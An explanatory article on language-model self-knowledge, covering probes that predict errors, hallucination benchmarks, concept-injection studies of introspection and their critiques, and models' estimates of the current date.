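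They found both kinds in the middle layers of the networks, and the best features worked for all four types of name. In the smallest Gemma model, "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name feature. The unknown-name features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs, although some of those titles may still have been in the training data.

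The features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smallest Gemma, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and also a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

But a model can recognise a name and still lack the fact in question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asks for a paper by a little-known researcher, the model replies that it can't name one. When the user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it names a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name activates the familiar-name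 features, and suppressing those features brings back the default refusal.

This matters for context shifts because the name often stays the same when the facts change. Pandas is among the most familiar software libraries, so if the firm's agent has a similar mechanism, the name would make it more likely to answer, even when the question is about version 3.1. An obscure country's customs code is more likely to trigger the warning.

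Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features whose activity differs between right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined to answer. In a small Gemma chat model, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on sentences about unknown or undisclosed information, such as a news report on a fire of unknown cause.

### Building a probe from the question alone

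A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, in this case whether the model is about to succeed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one that uses only the question:

1. They chose questions with short, checkable answers, of which the model would get some right and some wrong. The main set had 60,000 trivia questions.
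2. They fed each question to the model and saved its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the question, before the model wrote anything.
3. They let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong.
4. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction".
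5. Using 10,000 trivia questions set aside for this purpose, they compared layers of the network and kept the one that best separated right from wrong.
6. They tested the direction on trivia questions that had played no part in finding it, and then on other subjects.

Let *h* be the activations for a new question, *w* the correctness direction and *m* the midpoint between the two averages. The question's score is

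(*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|,

which measures how far it lies from the midpoint in the direction of success. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average is (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, then *w* is (2, 0) and *m* is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of success. The 4 makes no difference, because right and wrong answers had the same average for that number.

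The probe needs little training data. About 160 trivia questions were enough to give a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set. The probe's score can rank the firm's customs questions from safest to riskiest, but it isn't a probability. Converting it into a value for *p* requires marked answers, preferably to customs questions.

### Moving the probe to new subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the trivia-trained probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier, also trained on trivia, that used only the text of the question. The classifier could learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, but it had no access to the model's internal state. The table gives AUROCs for the largest of the six models, Llama 3.3 70B, and the probe's range across all six.

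| Test questions | Probe, all six models | Probe, Llama 70B | Stated confidence, Llama 70B | Question text only, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
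| Mathematics word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The text-only classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but it did worse than the probe on birth years, cities and sums for every model. This result is the best evidence that the probe detects something about the model itself, because a classifier that had only learned which trivia topics are hard would have little basis for predictions on other subjects.

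The activation probe performed close to chance on word problems that take several steps of reasoning. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model's stated confidence was a better predictor than the probe on both these problems and simple sums.

A model may contain a signal about a new subject even when a probe fails on it. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each set of questions, including the word problems, each worked reasonably well on its own subject. But the directions from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a probe trained on one was of little use on another. The trivia probe transferred best, probably because trivia covers so many topics. If that probe gives the firm's customs question a middling score, the firm can't tell whether the agent is unsure or the probe is using the wrong direction.

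Some of the models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. Those questions had the lowest probe scores, below most of the questions the models answered incorrectly. Some wrong answers with high scores were near misses, such as a birth year of 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The direction therefore seems to track something like confidence, and the models seem to abstain without being asked to only when that confidence is very low.

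### When the model reasons before it answers

Most of today's strongest models reason at length before they answer, and a probe applied to the question captures none of that reasoning. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, so the probes did not have to transfer from trivia. They tested gpt-oss-20b at three reasoning settings, took the majority answer from five attempts, and averaged the results over three sets of mathematics problems.

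| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

More reasoning made the model better and its failures harder to predict. This is plausibly because the outcome depends more on reasoning the model hasn't done yet. There are also fewer failures to train a probe on, 8% of problems instead of 13%. A small neural network recovered most of the lost predictive performance, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at the high reasoning setting but in a form that a linear probe can't read. Their other results make this less certain. When the task was to predict the model's success rate on a set of competition problems, the linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high setting, and the neural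 network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

The same competition problems came with difficulty ratings based on how students had done. Probes predicted these ratings from the activations almost equally well at every setting, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84. At the high setting, the activations therefore clearly indicated whether people would find a problem hard, but only weakly indicated whether the model itself would fail. The model also reasoned for longer on problems that people find hard, including many it could solve, so long reasoning is also a poor sign that it will fail.

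Imperfect probes can still help in choosing between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to one of five models or settings. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best of the five at about 70% lower cost. They did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

### Signals that need no training, and what the model reports

If a subject has no marked answers, the firm might prefer a method that needs none. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately, yes or no, and measure the probability of "yes" before it writes anything. They average the reading from the last layer at the last token with readings from earlier layers and tokens, using weights proportional to e^(−*d*²)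 at a distance of *d* steps from that final position. A reading one step away counts 37% as much as the final one, and a reading two steps away about 2% as much.

The method's AUROC, averaged over trivia, science questions and mathematics word problems, was 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for one with 14 billion. The final reading alone gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61. The method's main advantage is speed. On the word problems, it scored 0.67 with the largest model in 0.3 seconds per question, while the best method that needed the model's answer first scored 0.69 in 25 seconds. The method was poorly calibrated, so it is better suited to deciding which questions to look up first than to supplying a value for *p*.

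All of these methods need access to the model's activations, which companies selling closed models don't normally provide. A firm that rents such a model mostly has to rely on what the model writes, which can be worthless in an unfamiliar field. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, the hospital records of 300 patients and asked which would develop acute kidney injury. From the records alone, the model was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, with an average stated confidence of 0.86. Four worked examples raised accuracy to 68% and confidence to 0.94. Adding the factors that a conventional statistical model had weighed most heavily for each patient raised accuracy to 75%, but confidence stayed at 0.94. Confidence depended on whether the prompt contained examples, and a doctor could not have used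 it to judge which predictions to trust.

The conventional model, trained on 8,000 other patients, was right about 99% of the 105 patients it was surest of. Qwen, given the worked examples, was right about only 65% of these patients but was as confident as usual. Dasula and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the hospital data that general medical knowledge doesn't cover, which makes the setting unfamiliar. They trained a separate calibrator that compared the factors Qwen cited with those the conventional model used. The calibrator cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25 points to 8 and raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.71. However, it learned from patients whose outcomes were known, and a new subject may have no such cases.

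Dasula and colleagues did not examine Qwen's activations, so Qwen may have had a better signal than it reported. Gemma 3 27B had such a signal on trivia questions. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed the model its own answers and asked whether they were right. It accepted 68% of its wrong answers. A probe on the activations just after the answer predicted which wrong answers it would accept and which it would flag, with an AUROC of 0.96. The best prediction from its stated confidence and output probabilities reached 0.72. The probe also weakly predicted which errors the model would correct (0.61), while stated confidence did not predict this at all. The internal signal is more informative than the model's report, but it is available only after the model has answered.

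### How often models guess

With closed models, outsiders can at least observe whether a model abstains when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark for this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which have short, exact answers and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no tools, and the prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses of each kind, the "hallucination rate" is

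*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, 2 partially right and 24 wrong, and declines the other 14. Its hallucination rate is 24 / 40 = 60%, although only 28% of the 86 answers it gave were wrong.

Other measures called "hallucination rate" can give very different numbers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate on AA-Omniscience at 51%.

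In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these rates for newer models:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

All of them had the instruction to abstain when unsure, so they differ greatly in their willingness to guess. The benchmark's overall score, the Omniscience Index, makes it possible to estimate what the guessing costs. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If *A* is the share of correct answers and *H* the hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers is *H*(1 − *A*), so an index of *S* (written as a fraction) means that

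*A* = (*S* + *H*) / (1 + *H*).

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 48. If those scores come from the same settings as the rates above, Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% incorrectly. Opus gave roughly 7 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon. Opus is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which seems unlikely for customs declarations.

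A model can have a low rate without recognising what it doesn't know. Suppose two models would each get 100 out of 200 questions right if they had to answer them all. The first answers the 100 it knows and guesses wrongly on 25 of the rest, so it gives wrong answers to 25 of the 100 questions it doesn't get right, a rate of 25%. The second picks 80 questions at random, regardless of what it knows, and gets 40 right and 40 wrong. Its rate is 40 / 160, also 25%. Its accuracy is only 20%, against 50% for the first model, but this shows that it skipped questions it could have answered only because we know that both models could have got half of them right.

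Real leaderboards have the same problem. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 1%, but it is a tiny model that can achieve this by hardly ever answering. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and got only 16% of the questions right, while GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and got 39% right. Haiku still had the better index, about −6 against −10, because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

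Comparing a model with its predecessor is a little more informative. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. If the two models knew the same facts, Astra's extra abstentions must have fallen almost entirely on questions it would have got wrong, which would be a gain in recognition. But if Astra knows more, it could have declined some questions it would have got right and made up for them by correctly answering others that Sol did not. A tester would have to make Astra answer every question in a separate run and count how many of the previously declined questions it got right.

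## Whether this recognition is introspection

If a forced-answer run showed that most of the questions GPT-6 Astra declines are ones it would have got wrong, there would still be two possible explanations. The model might detect something about its own state, such as a failed attempt to recall the fact. Or it might recognise the kind of question, such as one about an obscure person, and have learned that it usually gets such questions wrong. Only the first is *introspection*, the ability to observe one's own internal states and report on them.

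The argument that models introspect, and could use this to judge their competence, has four steps:

1. Models report some of their internal states accurately.
2. These reports depend on the states themselves, and not only on the input.
3. Models therefore monitor their own processing.
4. A model that monitors its processing could also monitor its competence.

Most of the dispute is about the second and third steps.

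### Concept injection

A researcher can test whether a model's report depends on an internal state by changing that state without changing the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025) did this with nine Claude models. To get a vector representing a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added the vector to the model's activations.

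A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injection and named the concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models gave no false alarms. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

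Most trials still failed. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its reply. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything, then remarked on how calm the ocean was. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. The firm's agent gets no such explanation during an upgrade, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what it would notice unprompted.

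Lindsey set four criteria for introspection. A model's report about its own state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the report internally, without passing through words the model has already written. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state, such as "a thought about bread", and not just from a tendency to say "bread". Lindsey concedes that he did not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly. The yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence for it, since a tendency to say "bread" would not by itself lead the model to answer "yes".

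### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Normally, "gate" features in the later layers push the model to answer no. An injection activates many weak "evidence carrier" features, each sensitive to a change in a particular direction, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal levels during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

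Gemma's training seems to suppress its reports of injections. At a lower injection strength, it detected 10.8% of them. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this suppresses true reports as well as false ones. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which denied injections in its replies even though its activations showed clear signs of them. Those signs faded in the final layers. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and raised false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

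Yes-or-no questions are less reliable with small models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injections pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes" whatever the question was. The effect on the introspection question correlated at 0.999 with the effect on a factual question whose answer is no. *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on 14 open models, attributes such shifts to how confident the model was in its yes or no before the injection.

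Asking models where the injection happened avoids this problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten marked positions and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The text stayed the same, and the models had to give the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing. The researchers also found one or two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that help select the position. When they redirected these heads to a different position, the models most often reported that one.

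These experiments support the second step for injected states. The reports changed when only the activations changed, and interventions on the components between the injection and the answer changed the reports too.

### Games that require acting on confidence

What a model says about itself is hard to use as evidence of introspection, because its training data is full of people describing their thoughts. Psychologists who study animals can't ask for descriptions, so they let an animal skip a trial when it is uncertain and check whether it skips the ones it would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; ICLR 2026) adapts this method into two games for 17 models from 2024 and 2025.

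In the Delegate Game, Ackerman first shows the model a record of 50 questions that it and a simulated teammate answered, with feedback on the teammate's answers. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. It never has to state its confidence, but it should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong, which Ackerman identified in an earlier test.

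A model could also play well by delegating whatever looks difficult. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations to measure how closely delegation was related to the model's earlier errors after controlling for other factors, including topic, question length, human ratings of difficulty and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which means that correctness accounted for 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in decisions. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities to measure confidence, the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5, which accounts for just under a quarter of that variation.

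The models also misused the surface cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. OpenAI's models almost always favoured answering over delegating, even when that lost the team points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team ever scored higher than either member would have alone. It gained 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. It also earned more as the contract game went on.

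The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its answer was wrong, and must choose a different one without seeing what it chose before. Some answers change just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told that its first answer had been lost in transmission. If a hypothetical model changed 20% of its answers in that version and 60% in the game, its score would be (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

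A model could also score well by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for all three on multiple-choice questions, using models whose answer probabilities were available. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain. These three models were not the best at the Delegate Game, so predicting an answer and judging whether it will be right may be separate abilities.

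### The case against

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two necessary conditions. The first is *privileged access*, which means that the report must depend on information about the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you can recognise without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to go by what you do. The second is *second-order computation*, which means that the report must come from a representation about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

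Singh and colleagues first examined experiments that seemed to show privileged access. In one, Llama 3.1 8B read sentences about everyday actions, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. It did better than chance, apparently by consulting its activations. But a simple classifier did at least as well using only the model's initial representations of the words, before it had processed any context. When the researchers instead calculated the labels from a direction in the model's activations that was unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

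The second experiment concerned conflicts between what a model had learned and a claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Models had to predict which of three levels described the strength of their original belief. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that created the conflict, was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

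Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter test, under which a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider. They asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Another model could infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text.

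Concept injection satisfies the first condition, because the input contains no trace of the injection. Singh and colleagues' objection here concerns the second condition. They describe a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule would often be right, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it would not represent that state, just as a thermostat's metal strip does not represent the temperature. Nobody calls it introspection when a language model judges a film review to be negative, although that judgement uses hidden states, as all the model's computations do.

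In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were always true together. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. A model that detects tampering should not report an injection in this condition, but one that detects anything unusual might.

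Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some true detections, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern but failed when given three options.

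This counts against the claim that these models detect tampering specifically. Singh and colleagues accept that it is weaker evidence about second-order computation. A model might represent its own states without being able to distinguish a disturbance caused by the text from one caused by a researcher, and a model might pass the test by using a simple rule. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders can't modify them in this way.

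The Second Chance Game also doesn't establish whether the second condition is met. A model could work out its usual answer in the ordinary way and then avoid it, without representing anything about itself. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour.

### Detection without content

A model might detect that something is unusual without being able to identify what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. But neither named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept,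 its wrong guesses should have been related to it.

Two further experiments separated detecting an injection from identifying it. When the concept's name was already in the conversation, identification improved more than detection at every layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often, especially when the injection was in a later layer. They conclude that the model first detects an anomaly and later guesses its content, helped by the continuing injection, which makes the right word more likely. Macar and colleagues also found largely separate mechanisms for detection and identification.

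The evidence for detection was imperfect, because at one setting with strong detection, injections also led Qwen to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found more "yes" answers to the detection question than to any control question like this one in the layers they relied on.

In that case, the firm's agent might notice that something about the upgrade is odd but not know whether the library, the files or the instructions are responsible. Any explanation it gave could be a wrong guess, like "apple".

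### The defenders' replies

Lindsey claimed only "functional" introspective awareness. He wrote that the mechanism might be shallow and narrow, and that the ability may not have the philosophical significance it has in humans. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and on this point they disagree with him more about the term than about the evidence. They object that readers will take "introspective awareness" to mean more than the experiments establish.

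Zou and colleagues go further and reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection. They argue that detecting a change inside the model is introspective access by Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. They also provide evidence against part of the gaslight objection. When they replaced a marked word in the text with the concept's name, without an injection, the models rarely identified its position. So an odd word in the text did not have the same effect as an injection, at least in this task.

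Lederman and Mahowald also count detection without content as introspection, and note that people may work in a similar way. An influential theory from 1977 holds that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour after the fact. On this view, a model can still be introspecting if it only vaguely detects that something is wrong and then invents an explanation.

However, a model may need little access to its own internal states to find an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. In OLMo 3 32B, the probe reached 37.2% accuracy before the model had been trained, when its weights were still random. Guessing gives 11.1%. After a small part of the model's training, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance.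 The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, but a very simple classifier could already read the information it was reporting. This doesn't rule out introspection, but it weakens the inference that a model that can find an injection can also explain its answers or judge their reliability.

Models can also report natural states more accurately than artificial ones. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report signals such as the activation of a particular neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when they changed the neuron's value, many reports didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to predict the value from other information that usually went with it, a problem Morris and Plunkett (2025) had warned of in *tests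 of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Training on changed values made the reports follow the neuron, and also improved them on unfamiliar kinds of text. However, the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

A low chance of success occurs naturally and isn't injected, so a model's ability to detect injections doesn't show that its confidence reports depend on whatever will make it fail. A report could be accurate without depending on that cause.

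Singh and colleagues ask for evidence about the model's internal organisation, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) offer some in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences that the training data never stated. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight it gave to features such as price and noise. At an early checkpoint, its choices matched the intended preferences well (correlation 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its own choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they had never trained it on reports.

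They then compared which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting, in 32 pairs of models with accurate and inaccurate reports. The overlap averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means complete overlap. This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same representations as the choices. This overlap is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, though a shared cause need not be a representation about the choice. The early checkpoint also shows that a model can be good at a task before it can describe how it does it.

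### What the dispute means for competence

None of these papers explains what its results mean for an agent deciding whether to attempt a task, so the following argument is an inference from those results.

For some purposes, the agent needs only a general sense that something is unusual. In the earlier pandas example, reading the release notes cost 0.05 and raised the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.95. At the same stakes, that lifts the value of an attempt from −0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 1.25. If the notes help only when the version is new, and the agent would otherwise go ahead from memory, reading pays whenever the chance of a new version is above

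0.05 / 1.25 = 4%.

A warning that is usually false would still be worth acting on. It wouldn't matter whether an odd prompt or an odd internal state had triggered it, so the confusion in the gaslight trials would do little harm here. Misses would do more harm than false alarms. Opus 4.1's record of no false alarms and about 20% detection is therefore the wrong balance for this job, and Gemma's 63.8% detection with 7.3% false alarms would be better. At a threshold of 4%, though, a standing rule to read the notes before every upgrade would do nearly as well, and it would catch cases where nothing seems unusual, such as a request to upgrade pandas.

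An agent needs more than a general warning when it has to decide whether it can do the task itself. Suppose the firm could use either its current agent or one whose training data includes pandas 3.1. Both get the same request, and neither can open the notes. The first succeeds with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.95. With a developer available for 0.5, an agent should attempt the task only if its probability of success is above 0.9, so the first should ask and the second should go ahead.

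A cue that depends only on the request, such as how obscure or difficult it looks, has the same value for both agents. If each turns the cue into the same estimate *s*, then

|*s* − 0.7| + |*s* − 0.95| ≥ 0.25,

so at least one estimate is off by 0.125 or more. Both agents will also make the same choice, which is wrong for one of them. If both attempt the upgrade, the first gets −0.5 instead of the 0.5 it would get by asking. If both ask, the second gives up 0.25.

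To choose correctly, the agents need information that differs between them, but it need not come from introspection. A model might have learned its training cutoff as a fact, much as it learns that it is a language model, and a record of its past results would also help. The information also doesn't have to meet Singh and colleagues' second condition. A crude rule based on activation size would be good enough for the firm if it predicted failures.

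Privileged access matters more, because a model may have no record of past results on a new subject and no learned fact to rely on. The success probes gave some evidence that activations contain privileged information, and the Delegate Game suggests that models use a little of it. A more direct test is to ask models with different training cutoffs the same questions and see whether each is more confident on the questions it can answer.

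## Knowing the date and where training data ends

A known training cutoff helps the firm's agent only if it also knows today's date. The world has had time to change from the cutoff until today, which for Claude Fable 5.1 on 5 December 2026 means a little over five months. Suppose, with an invented rate, that new versions of pandas come out at random times, about once a year. The chance of at least one new version in *g* months is then

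1 − e^(−*g*/12),

or 34% after five months. It passes 4%, the level at which reading the release notes pays for itself, after only two weeks. But an agent that takes its cutoff for today's date arrives at a gap of zero and has no reason to read anything.

An agent that puts today's date too early or its training cutoff too late underestimates the time between them, and so relies on outdated knowledge. The opposite errors usually do less harm, because they mostly make the agent look up information it already has.

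Language models have no clock, so the date has to come from the prompt or a tool. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps give Claude the date in a system prompt at the start of every conversation. That prompt doesn't apply to the API, which other firms' programs use to access the model, so a firm building its own agent should supply the date itself.

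If a model isn't told the current date, its training cutoff is a poor guess. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, two months after its training data ends, and promises not to retire it for at least a year. People will therefore use it until at least 14 months after the cutoff. If they use it evenly over that year, the best guess for the current date is about eight months after the cutoff.

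### Two versions of the current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure what year models assume it is by default.

The researchers inferred the *associative year* from verb tense. They gave a model the words "In [year] there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", which implies that 1960 is in the past. The associative year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were". The *declarative year* is the average of the years the model gives in response to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

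The associative year was a good estimate of where the training data ends. Across 13 base models, which have learned to predict general text but not yet to act as assistants, it was off by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which compares versions of the same documents from different months and picks the month whose versions the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. The associative year was too early for eight models and too late for one.

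The two years appear at different stages of training. Van Adrichem and colleagues could trace this in OLMo 2 because its developers publish its training data. After the first stage, on general web text, the associative years were 2021 and 2022 in the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. A second stage, on a smaller and more selective collection, moved them to 2023 and 2024, and later training changed them little. Counts of which verbs accompany which years in the data moved in the same direction, so the associative year seems to reflect how people write about past and future years.

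The declarative year was unstable until supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. Before it, the smaller model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, every answer was 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the example conversations, the model output 2223. When they removed all examples containing a number of 1,000 or more, it consistently output 2021. So fine-tuning made the model give one consistent answer, and the years in the conversations largely determined what that answer was.

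They also asked about 18 facts that change periodically, such as the most recent host city of the Winter Olympics. The base OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff 4% of the time and an older answer 81% of the time. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. A model asked about "the latest version" of something may therefore describe a version older than the newest one in its training data.

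### A date in the prompt

To test whether a prompt could update both years, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model with the year stated in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They then gave it each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. The year the model stated matched the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7%. Direct edits to the model's weights could change either year, but edits that changed one left the other almost unchanged.

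The 1.7% match rate overstates the problem for an agent a few months past its cutoff. The associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 target years could have matched, and about 6 did. The model's default year could account for only one of those matches, so the prompt must have changed the associative year in the others. The prompt worked for about half the target years near the cutoff and for none further away.

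Some larger models did better. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both repeated every year correctly, but the associative year matched 53.3% of the time for Qwen3.5-27B and only 1.1% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B.

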